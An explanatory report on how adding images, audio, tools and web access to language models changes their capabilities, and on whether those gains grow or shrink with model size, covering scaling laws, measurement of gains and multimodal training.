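# Multimodal and Tool-Using AI Agents: What New Inputs, Tools and Internet Access Add, and Whether the Gains Continue with Model Size

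## Base models, modalities, tools and scaling curves

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Developers can turn it into a multimodal, tool-using AI agent by letting it also take in photographs, speech and video, connecting it to other programs such as a calculator or a code interpreter, giving it internet access, and leaving it to work through a task over many steps.

Many people have expected new inputs, tools and internet access to bring AI closer to general intelligence, roughly the ability to do most of the intellectual work that humans do. How far these additions do so depends partly on the underlying model, and models keep growing. A calculator might help a small model that makes arithmetic mistakes but add almost nothing to a large one, or only the large model might be competent enough to use it well. Whether a model with an addition keeps improving as it grows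 is a separate question from whether its lead over the same model without the addition grows or shrinks, because the model can keep improving while its lead shrinks to nothing.

### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To produce text, a program picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The same process produces essays, computer code and requests to use a calculator.

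The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. During pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, developers run the network on a very large body of text. At each position, they compare the prediction with the token that came next, then adjust the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable.

Loss measures how badly a model's predictions miss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.25 gives 1.39, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 1 gives 0. The loss on a test text is the average over all its tokens. Some researchers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the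 loss. A loss of 1.39 is a perplexity of 4, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Training a model only to predict text is surprisingly useful. Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, points out in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that a good predictor of text is equivalent to a good compressor of text. He argues that most other AI techniques only harness the intelligence that this training produces. But a model can predict text well without being very useful. In *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction*, even relatively small models consistently outperformed people at predicting ordinary web text. Those small models were still far less capable than people at answering questions or writing code.

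Post-training follows pretraining and includes fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning, in which the network tries tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), credits post-training with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Pretraining loss measures none of what post-training adds. Many writers use "base model" to mean the network after pretraining alone. Here it refers more broadly to the trained network before anyone adds the inputs, tools or internet access under study, whether or not it has gone through post-training.

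### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its training data or its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the usual accounting. Running one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. With N parameters and D training tokens, the total is therefore

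C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan's group trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. Loss fell as a power law in each of model size, data and compute, as long as neither of the other two was the bottleneck. Under a power law, each doubling cuts the loss by the same percentage, and doubling the parameters cut it by about 5 percent. Whether the network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide made little difference.

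The form most people now quote comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who fitted it to more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, and E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since text is never fully predictable. For example, "I like" can be followed by "chocolate" or "cheese". The second and third terms are the penalties for having a finite number of parameters and training on a finite amount of text. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, a, b and E from the runs, and the values vary with the data and with how a developer splits text into tokens.

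As an illustration, if a were 0.3, multiplying the number of parameters by ten would halve the second term, and halving it again would take another factor of ten. The other two terms would not change. Increasing size alone therefore brings smaller and smaller improvements, and the total cannot fall below E + B/D^b, which only more data can lower.

A developer with a fixed compute budget must split it between model size and training data. Substituting C/(6N) for D and setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that loss is lowest when aA/N^a = bB/D^b. When the two exponents are about equal, parameters and tokens should grow in proportion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) identifies the near-equality of the exponents as the reason the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays almost constant across budgets. The rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per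 parameter.

The 2020 paper had instead recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to the earlier experiments, which used one fixed training schedule for every run and mostly very small models. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that the earlier paper also left the parameters that store the vocabulary out of its count, while the later one included them.

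Hoffmann's group then tested its advice by training Chinchilla, a model that used about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and trained on over four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher and the other models below on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, it scored 67.5 percent, more than seven points above Gopher.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute by 6ND (FLOP) |
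|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |

(The 6ND figures are approximations. Hoffmann's group puts Gopher's real total at 5.76 × 10²³.)

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) measures the benefit of the better split as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to increase to get the same improvement with the old split. The gain is 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and about 4 for models the size of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM.

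These laws predict a model's loss, but they don't predict its abilities. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had forecast which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. The formula also has no term for a camera, a calculator or a search engine. Researchers have fitted similar laws to models that train on images and sound, but attaching a calculator to a trained model doesn't change N, D or L, so researchers need experiments to find out how it affects the model's answers.

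### One receipt, several setups

Suppose someone has a photo of a receipt and wants to know the sales tax due. The receipt lists a lamp at 64.90, two cushions at 18.75 each and a notebook at 7.35. The total is 109.75, and the local tax rate was 8.25 percent when the model's developers collected their training text.

A text-only model cannot accept the photograph as input, so the user has to type out the items. The model must then add them up, recall the rate for that town and multiply, all by predicting tokens. The right answer is 9.05, but a weak model may well produce 9.15 in an equally confident sentence.

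A modality is a kind of data that a model takes in or produces, such as text, images, audio or video. A model that accepts images as well as text can take the photograph directly as input. An encoder turns the picture into a series of numerical vectors, which the network processes along with the text. The user doesn't have to type out the contents, and the model can use details the user might have left out, like the shop's address or a mark beside a tax-exempt item. The model can also misread the picture and take 64.90 for 84.90.

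The next addition is a calculator. A tool is an outside program that the model can call and whose output is added to the model's input. The harness is the program around the model that runs its tool calls, manages its context and decides when it stops. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, the harness recognises it, runs the calculator and inserts the result into the text. The model then continues predicting from there. The multiplication is now exact, but if the lamp's price was wrong to begin with, the calculator will return 10.70, which is still the wrong answer.

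Suppose the town raised its rate to 8.5 percent after the model's training cutoff. Better image recognition or arithmetic wouldn't reveal the change, but a model with web access can search for the tax office's page, read the new rate and calculate the correct answer, 9.33. It can also retrieve the neighbouring town's page by mistake, or one from three years ago.

Each of these is a different setup, meaning a base model with a fixed set of modalities, tools and permissions. Permissions matter because letting a model read a tax office's website is very different from letting it submit a return there. An agent is a model in a harness that lets it take many steps toward a goal and see the result of each. For example, an agent preparing a tax return might go through a folder of 200 receipts, fill in a spreadsheet, check the totals and submit the return.

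This small case shows the reasons to expect each addition to raise capability. Images and audio contain information that nobody has written down, and developers can use them both as training data and as inputs. Programs can do exactly the calculations that a neural network would approximate. The web has information about events after training and facts too obscure for the model to have retained. The ability to act lets the model complete a task as well as answer questions about it. The case also gives some reason to doubt that the gains from every addition will change in the same way as models grow. A large enough model might multiply 109.75 by 0.0825 without a tool, but no model, however large, can have learned a tax rate that was set after its training ended.

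### The "unhobbling" argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for this expectation in June 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of Situational Awareness. The essay divides progress from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023 among larger training runs, better algorithms and "unhobbling", his term for removing obvious handicaps that keep a model from using abilities it already has. A person who had to answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that came to mind would do badly, and so did models until users prompted them to write out their steps. Aschenbrenner also counts giving models tools as unhobbling, and compares a model without them to a person without a calculator or computer.

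On SWE-bench, a test made of real software problems, GPT-4 solved about 2 percent alone and 14 to 23 percent inside the harness of a coding agent called Devin. On agent tasks from the evaluation group METR, GPT-4 scored 5 percent after pretraining alone, 20 percent in the version OpenAI released, and nearly 40 percent with better post-training, tools and scaffolding (an arrangement of several model calls that plan, propose and criticise). Aschenbrenner also cites a survey by the research group Epoch AI, which found that techniques of this sort typically improved results on many benchmarks as much as using 5 to 30 times more compute would.

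Aschenbrenner forecast that by 2027 these gains, combined with larger models, would turn chatbots into something like a remote colleague. He expected multimodal models to speed this up, because a model that can read a screen can use a whole computer and doesn't need to be given tools one at a time. He thought this would take somewhat better base models than GPT-4, "but possibly not even that much better."

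The essay is weaker evidence about tools than it looks, because "unhobbling" covers both changes to the network itself, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and things added around a finished network. METR's first jump, from 5 to 20 percent, came from post-training, and its second mixes post-training with tools and scaffolding. Nearly all the examples also concern a single generation of model, so they cannot show how a gain changes with size. The closest is a coding test on which GPT-3.5 with simple scaffolding beat GPT-4 without it, which shows that scaffolding can make up for using a weaker model. But Aschenbrenner gives no score for GPT-4 with the same scaffolding, so we can't tell whether the stronger model gained more or less from it.

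The essay acknowledges that gains from unhobbling are hard to measure on the same scale as compute, that the error bars are large, and that progress might stall at expert chatbots.

### Size, compute and release date

Any claim about "larger models" needs to specify a measure of size. People use at least three, which can rank models differently: parameter count (the literal measure), training compute and release date. Training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters, so MT-NLG had more than seven times Chinchilla's parameters but used only about one and a half times its compute, and it still performed worse.

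Since 2022, parameter count has become a less reliable guide to training compute. The rule of 20 training tokens per parameter minimises loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers train small models far past that ratio to make them cheap to use. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, about the amount Meta used for Llama 3, takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is more than Gopher took, although Gopher has 35 times as many parameters. Parameter count is also a weaker guide to compute for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token.

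Developers of leading models rarely publish either number. One exception is xAI, which, according to the commentator Alan D. Thompson, disclosed that Grok-3 and Grok-4 are based on a model with 3 trillion parameters. Our World in Data notes that about half of the 1,102 "notable" models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. Epoch AI calculates compute from parameters and data, or from hardware and training time, when developers report them. When developers report nothing, it estimates compute from benchmark performance. These estimates are reasonable for tracking the industry but harder to use for studying how benchmark scores depend on compute, because they are derived from those scores.

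Outside estimates of training compute can also be far from the true figure. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said most of the Claude models released that year, including some at the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The highest estimate in Epoch AI's database is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

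That leaves release date, which is always public and so tends to become the stand-in for scale. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on its own unpublished code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart with little difference in pretraining loss, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The test set is small, and the chart may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. But if the loss was even roughly flat between those two models, a study finding that tools help GPT-5.2 less than GPT-4 would be evidence about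 post-training and would show very little about scale.

The same pattern appears in open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open models with equal pretraining loss and found that newer ones still scored higher on an index of many benchmarks. Scores at fixed loss rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to closed models. The clearest evidence about size comes from families of models that one developer trained with the same recipe at several published sizes. Those families are mostly small or old by 2026 standards, so research on the largest models usually has to rely on release dates and size estimates.

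## How to tell whether a gain grows or shrinks with model size

Suppose a researcher runs every model in one family on the same tasks, with and without a tool. The scores can answer four questions, which people often run together:

- Does the equipped model's score still rise with size?
- Does the gain (the score with the tool minus the score without it) rise or fall with size?
- Does a small model with the tool match a large model without it?
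- Does the ranking of the models stay the same once they all have the tool?

*Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (2026) reports a larger gain from tools for a small model than for a large one. On EB-ALFRED, a benchmark of household chores for a simulated robot, Qwen3-8B scored 20 percent without tools and 72 percent with them, a gain of 52 points. Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many parameters, went from 37 percent to 77 percent, a gain of 40 points. The small model with tools scored almost twice as high as the large model without them, but the large model was still ahead when both had tools, so these results could be used to argue either that tools let small models beat large ones or that size still matters.

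Something similar can happen while a single model trains. In *Tool-to-Self* (2026), researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning with access to visual tools and tracked how much more accurate it was with the tools than without them. The gap peaked at 6.4 points after 125 training steps and later fell to 3.6, but the task score kept rising after the gap began to shrink. The model was probably learning to do some of the tools' work itself. This isn't evidence about size, but a larger model might close the gap in the same way.

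### Substitutes and complements

An addition is a substitute for model size if its gain shrinks as models grow, and a complement if its gain grows. On a graph of performance against training compute, the lines for models with and without the tool converge if it is a substitute and spread apart if it is a complement. If the lines are parallel, the tool helps every model equally. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) draws a similar distinction for better training methods, which can either shift the whole line or change its slope.

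Recent results differ on whether tools help stronger models less or more. In *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026), access to the mathematics program SageMath raised the scores of open-weight models by 15.3 points on average and those of closed frontier models by only 6.5, so the tool looks like a substitute for model ability. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a geochemistry simulator looks more like a complement to it, adding 41.5 points for Claude Opus, 37.5 for GPT-5.4 and 15 for GPT-5.1, but lowering Gemini 3 Flash Preview's score by 17. Neither study isolates the effect of size, because the models come from different developers and generations. The SageMath study also attributes part of the difference to the open models' lower starting scores, and it isn't obvious how to compare gains from different starting points.

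### Points, errors and odds

Whether a gain grows or shrinks with model size can depend on how it is measured. Suppose a tool raises a small model's score from 20 to 40 percent and a large model's from 80 to 90 percent. The small model gains more percentage points (20 versus 10), but the large model eliminates a larger share of its errors (half versus a quarter).

| Measure of the gain | Small model (20% to 40%) | Large model (80% to 90%) |
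|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 10 |
| Share of errors removed | 25% | 50% |
| Increase in log-odds | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The tool raises the small model's odds from 0.25 to 0.67 and the large model's from 4 to 9, which increases their log-odds by about 1.0 and 0.8. So the gain from the tool shrinks with model size when measured in percentage points, grows when measured as the share of errors removed, and changes little when measured in log-odds.

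Which measure to use depends on what you want to know. Points measure how many more tasks a business will get done. The share of errors matters more to someone who needs long runs without a failure, because the large model goes from failing once in 5 tasks to once in 10, while the small one still fails more often than it succeeds. Log-odds are useful for comparing models across a wide range of scores. *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues) uses them because a point gained near the top of a benchmark often represents more improvement than one gained in the middle. Going from 94 to 95 percent adds 0.19 to the log-odds, compared with 0.04 for going from 50 to 51 percent. But this only works if a model can reach the top of the scale. If 5 percent of a benchmark's tasks are broken, a model scoring 94 percent is already almost perfect, and the log-odds will understate how good it is.

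The ceiling effect is the shrinking of measurable gains as scores approach the maximum. A model that already scores 95 percent can't gain more than 5 points from any tool. There is a similar problem at the floor, where a model fails at so many other steps that the tool rarely gets a chance to help. To see how much this can distort a result, take an imaginary tool that adds exactly 1 to the log-odds of every model:

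| Score without the tool | Score with the tool | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 |
| 20% | 40.5% | 20.5 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 80% | 91.6% | 11.6 |
| 95% | 98.1% | 3.1 |

A researcher would call this tool a complement after testing models that score between 5 and 50 percent, but a substitute after testing models that score between 50 and 95 percent.

The household chores result is less clear for the same reason. The gain falls from 52 points for the small model to 40 for the large one, but the tools remove nearly the same share of each model's failures, 65 percent for the small model and 63 percent for the large one.

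Some results hold whatever units are used to measure the gain, such as when a tool helps one model and hurts another, or when a small model starts behind a large one but finishes ahead once both have the tool. But even the sign of a gain can depend on the harness. In the geochemistry result, the simulator helped the stronger models and hurt Gemini Flash, which lost points mostly by failing to give any answer. With the overhead of navigating the simulator's output removed, Gemini Flash scored 47 percent, 6.5 points better than its best result without the tool.

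The other three questions don't have this problem with units, because they only ask which of two scores is higher.

### Whether the ranking survives

Most of the evidence about rankings comes from changing the whole harness, which usually changes the tools and the prompts together. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 22 agent benchmarks and estimated how reliable the rankings were, on a scale from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (perfectly repeatable). Rankings of fixed pairs of model and harness scored 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the models themselves, which ought to hold across harnesses, scored 0.15 to 0.84, depending on the benchmark. Adding tasks would barely make the model rankings more reliable, because most benchmarks had results from only two or three harnesses.

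*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tests whether a smaller set of tasks ranks complete agents in the same order as the full benchmark. It finds that the rankings still match when the harness changes, even though the scores become hard to predict. This is compatible with a model moving up or down the ranking when someone puts it in a different harness.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) has a small example of a model's rank changing with the harness setting. On 15 customer-service tasks, GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku under one setting, tied with Claude Sonnet under another and came last under a third. Each task is worth almost 7 percentage points, so some of this could be luck.

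### Compute-equivalent gain

A calculator and a web browser help with different tasks, so it's hard to compare a 10-point gain from one with a 10-point gain from the other. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert both into compute-equivalent gains. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the addition.
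2. Measure its score with the addition.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the addition would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, if scores rise 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a tool that adds 7 points has a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(7/10), or about 5.

The third step needs a curve relating compute to score, and the answer depends on the curve's shape, so converting gains to compute still involves a choice of scale. In the earlier example, a tool lifts a small model from 20 to 40 percent and a large one from 80 to 90. If the large model took 100 times as much compute to train and scores rise in a straight line, at 30 points per tenfold increase in compute, the tool helps the small model as much as 4.6 times the training compute would, and the large one as much as 2.2 times would. If scores instead follow an S-shaped curve that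 is straight in log-odds, the multiples are 5.1 and 3.8.

The large model's figure is also a guess, because no tested model without the tool scored 90 percent. *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?* (2026), a study of lookup tables attached to language models, handles this problem sensibly. It estimates how large a model without a table would need to be to match the loss of a model with one, by drawing straight lines between the results for the plain models that the researchers trained. It marks every estimate beyond the largest of those models.

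### The 2023 estimates and what followed

Davidson and colleagues searched published results, rather than running their own experiments, for cases where a small model with an addition beat a larger model without it. They used the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the gain from the addition. For example, Toolformer, a model of about 6.7 billion parameters that had learned to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain from tools was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

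| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search engine and other tools) | more than 20 | facts, maths and questions about dates |
| WebGPT (web browser) | more than 13 | long-form question answering |
| Retrieval from a text database | more than 43 | one next-word prediction dataset |
| Chain of thought (writing out the steps) | more than 9 | many benchmarks |
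| LATS (an agent that searches over possible actions) | more than 10 | HumanEval, a coding benchmark |

These results are mostly best cases. Toolformer had a translation tool but showed no significant improvement at translation, and retrieval made almost no difference on two of the four datasets in its study. But any extra training the additions needed typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute.

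The figures for retrieval are weak evidence on whether gains grow with model size. On C4, a dataset of web text, a model with 172 million parameters and retrieval beat a plain model with 1.5 billion, and one with 425 million and retrieval beat a plain model with 7.5 billion. Davidson and colleagues give these as gains of 8 and 17, so retrieval looks like a complement to size, helping more as models grow. But both numbers depend on which sizes of plain model were available for comparison, so the true gain could have been flat or falling.

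The estimates have other weaknesses, most of which the paper acknowledges:

- Toolformer and GPT-3 come from different families, so tools aren't the only difference between them.
- The largest PaLM model, used for the chain-of-thought figure, had too little training data for its size. A properly trained model would have been harder to match.
- If extra compute barely improves a benchmark score, almost any improvement counts as an enormous amount of compute. One estimate for a maths benchmark, covering fine-tuning and majority voting, came to 1.2 million.
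- Researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their method does well.
- For some tasks, such as finding the tax rate that changed after training, the measure has no meaning.

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to correct for the choice of benchmarks by guessing each method's compute-equivalent gain on an "average task". They guessed 8 for WebGPT, 2 for retrieval and 7 for Toolformer. Multiplying these gives 112, but they estimated the total at 16 because the three overlap. They call these numbers very rough. They also came to think compute-equivalent gain had serious flaws, and they tentatively recommend that future work focus mostly on trends in raw performance.

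More recent estimates mostly concern changes to the network or its training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares GPT-4o with o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. It fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of earlier GPT models and finds a gain of about 9 on a test of graduate-level science questions. Across benchmarks and models, the central estimate is about 10, with a range from 1 to 100. Part of that gain comes from the models thinking for longer when they answer. There was too little data to make the same estimate for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok.

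In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) treat the gain as a function of compute instead of a single number, and estimate it by training models at several sizes. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was about 8 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at reaching a fairly high loss, and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower one. By this measure, the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Several later refinements to the transformer gave about the same gain at every size. They also found that a set of improvements expected to give a combined gain of 21.7 times gave only 7.9 times when used together. The models were tiny, with under 30 million parameters, but the same method would work for tools.

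### What a sound test needs

The models should come from one family, for the reasons given in the previous section, and span more than two sizes. They should also share a harness, and researchers should put the same effort into tuning it for each model. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of its models and did less for the others. That is reasonable for finding out what the best models can do, but if the largest model gets the most careful setup, tools will look more like complements to model size than they are.

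Researchers also need to run each test several times. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) looked at five cases in which the same model and harness appeared on a coding leaderboard more than once. The scores typically differed by 5.4 points, although some of the harnesses may have changed between submissions. The difference between two gains is even noisier, because it depends on four scores. In the example of the 20-point and 10-point gains, if each score came from a single run on 100 separate tasks, the difference between the gains would have a standard error of about 8 points, so a 10-point difference could easily be chance. Using the same tasks throughout and averaging over several runs both reduce the noise.

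Tasks that almost every model passes, or almost every model fails, provide little information. Ndzomga recommends keeping tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier agents solved. This range works for comparing similar models, but a task of medium difficulty for a small model may be trivial for one a hundred times larger. A study of model size therefore needs tasks over a wide range of difficulty, and it should report the raw scores so that readers can calculate the gain in the units they prefer.

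Giving a model a tool usually also gives it a longer prompt, more turns and often far more tokens to work with. In the SageMath study, some open models used 54 to 99 times as many tokens with the tool as without it. One way to separate these effects is to test a placebo tool, which looks the same to the model but returns irrelevant output. *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (Bellam, 2026) uses this method. If the placebo raises scores as much as the real tool, the extra turns and tokens explain the gain. The test still needs a run with no tool, because irrelevant output can mislead a model and make the real tool look better than it is.

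## Training images and sound into a language model, and how the result scales

Developers can attach a calculator to a finished language model, but a network that has only processed text needs further training before it can use a photograph. The gain from images is also harder to define than the gain from a tool. A text-only model can't attempt most questions about a photo, so the difference between its score and a multimodal model's is a poor measure of how the advantage changes with size. Researchers mostly study loss instead. They check whether a multimodal model's loss falls with size as fast as a text-only model's, and how much worse or better a model gets at text when it also learns images or sound.

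### Turning pixels and sound into input

A language model converts each text token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and images must be converted into vectors too. The simplest method starts by cutting the image into patches. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels and cut it into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a patch of 196 pixels contains 588 numbers. A projection, here a single layer of trained weights, converts those numbers into a vector of the same length as a text token's. The network then processes the 256 image vectors together with the text.

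Most multimodal models put an encoder before the projection. An encoder is a separate network that has already learned to represent images, often by matching pictures with their captions. In the receipt photo, a projection alone passes on the light and dark pixels of each patch, while an encoder's vectors may already distinguish a 6 from an 8.

A third method turns the image into discrete tokens, which lets a language model produce images the way it produces text, by predicting the next token. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, used a network that compresses a picture from 196,608 numbers into 1,024 tokens, each one of 8,192 possible codes. A matching decoder turns the codes back into a picture, with some loss of detail. They treated speech the same way, with 50 tokens per second and 2,000 possible codes.

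### Late fusion and early fusion

Late fusion joins a separately trained image encoder to a language model, and early fusion feeds image patches directly into one shared network. Late fusion is popular because developers can reuse two finished networks and only have to train them to work together. But those networks learned from different data with different objectives, so they may not fit together well. A native multimodal model avoids this problem by training on several modalities together from the start.

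Shukor and colleagues tested whether a separate encoder has any advantage in itself. They trained 457 models with 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters from scratch, including the encoders in the late-fusion models. Loss fell in proportion to C^−0.0492 for early fusion and C^−0.0494 for late fusion, where C is training compute. In both cases, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent. The exponent for GPT-3, which was trained only on text, is −0.048, so the multimodal models improved with compute at about the same rate.

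Early fusion performed slightly better than late fusion at small sizes, but the gap closed as the models grew. Early fusion also trained faster and used less memory. After fine-tuning, an early-fusion model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 47.6 percent on questions about images, compared with 46.8 percent for late fusion.

Late fusion is still attractive in practice because the language model already exists. Shukor and colleagues compared a model trained from scratch with one that started from a language model trained on more than 2 trillion tokens of text. On image captions, the model from scratch caught up after fewer than 100 billion multimodal tokens. On plain text and on interleaved documents (web pages with pictures among the paragraphs), catching up could take a trillion. A developer who already has a language model can therefore save a lot of compute by starting from it. If the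 compute used to train that language model is counted too, native training may need less in total.

*NaViL* (2025) reports that the best size for the image encoder in a late-fusion model grows with the size of the language model, so developers who attach the same encoder to ever larger language models may be limiting those models' performance. *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) predicts a finished model's performance on image tasks from the language model's ability at text and the amount of multimodal training. This method doesn't require knowing how much text the language model was trained on, which most developers don't publish.

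### Mixture-of-experts models

In a dense network, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers with several parallel versions, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The largest model fitted in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) has 8.3 billion parameters, of which 2.6 billion are active per token. In each expert layer, the router sends each token to two of 16 experts, and one further expert processes every token. The compute per token depends on the active parameters, so a developer can add experts without needing much more compute to run the model.

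Mixture-of-experts designs are attractive for multimodal models because text and images could use different experts instead of competing for the same parameters. Shukor and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models clearly beat dense ones with the same number of active parameters. The advantage was largest for small models and shrank as they grew, so in this range experts substitute for size. Letting the router learn where to send each token also worked better than reserving some experts for images and others for text.

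It isn't clear how far experts specialise when the router can send any token to any expert. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, found that most experts in their model mainly handled text, and that later layers had more experts for images or for both. Khandelwal and colleagues found almost no specialisation. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the difference in how text and image tokens were routed was below 0.03 at every model size, and it fell as the models grew. They suspect the cause is the part of the training objective that pushes the router to use all experts equally, but Tong and colleagues used such an objective too. Another possible reason is that Tong and colleagues' model had 256 small experts instead of 16.

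### The first multimodal scaling laws

*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) showed that loss on images, video and image-text pairs follows a power law plus a constant, as it does for text. It left open what happens when one model learns several modalities. Training on one modality can make the model better at another (cross-modal transfer) or worse at it (interference).

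Aghajanyan and colleagues ran more than 250 experiments with models of 8 million to 30 billion parameters and seven kinds of data, including text, images, speech, code and molecules. For a model trained on equal amounts of two kinds of data, i and j, they fitted

L = ½[L(N, Dᵢ) + L(N, Dⱼ)] − Cᵢⱼ + Aᵢⱼ/N^a + Bᵢⱼ/(Dᵢ + Dⱼ)^b

The first term is the average loss of two separate models. Cᵢⱼ is the most that training on both kinds of data together can reduce the loss. The last two terms are the loss added by competition between the two kinds of data, and they shrink as the model and the data grow. A small model does worse than two separate ones because this added loss exceeds Cᵢⱼ, but a large enough model does better.

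For speech and text, the formula placed the break-even point needing the least compute at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. The researchers then trained models with 350 million, 2.7 billion and 30 billion parameters, and the 30-billion model reached positive transfer. This result is better evidence than the fitted curves, because the formula makes competition between modalities fade with size regardless of the data, but it covers only one pair of modalities.

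The constants in such laws also depend heavily on the setup. In this study, image loss fell with model size with an exponent of 0.13. Three years later, Khandelwal and colleagues found an exponent of 0.50 using different image tokens, data and architecture.

### One law for text, images and audio

Khandelwal and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models at six sizes, from 457 million to 8.3 billion total parameters, on up to 150 billion tokens. Their 268 runs covered each modality alone, pairs, all three together, and cases where the model saw the same images or audio up to five times. The law they fitted for the loss on a modality m is

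Lₘ = Eₘ + Aₘ / [N · exp(cₘ(1 − hₘ))]^αₘ + Bₘ / [Uₘ · φ(rₘ) · exp(Σ vₖ→ₘ hₖ)]^βₘ

Here hₘ is the modality's share of all training tokens, Uₘ is its number of unique tokens, and rₘ is how many times the model sees each one. The sum runs over the other modalities. If there are no other modalities and no repeats, this is the standard law for a text-only model. Otherwise, an effective parameter count replaces N and an effective token count replaces the actual one.

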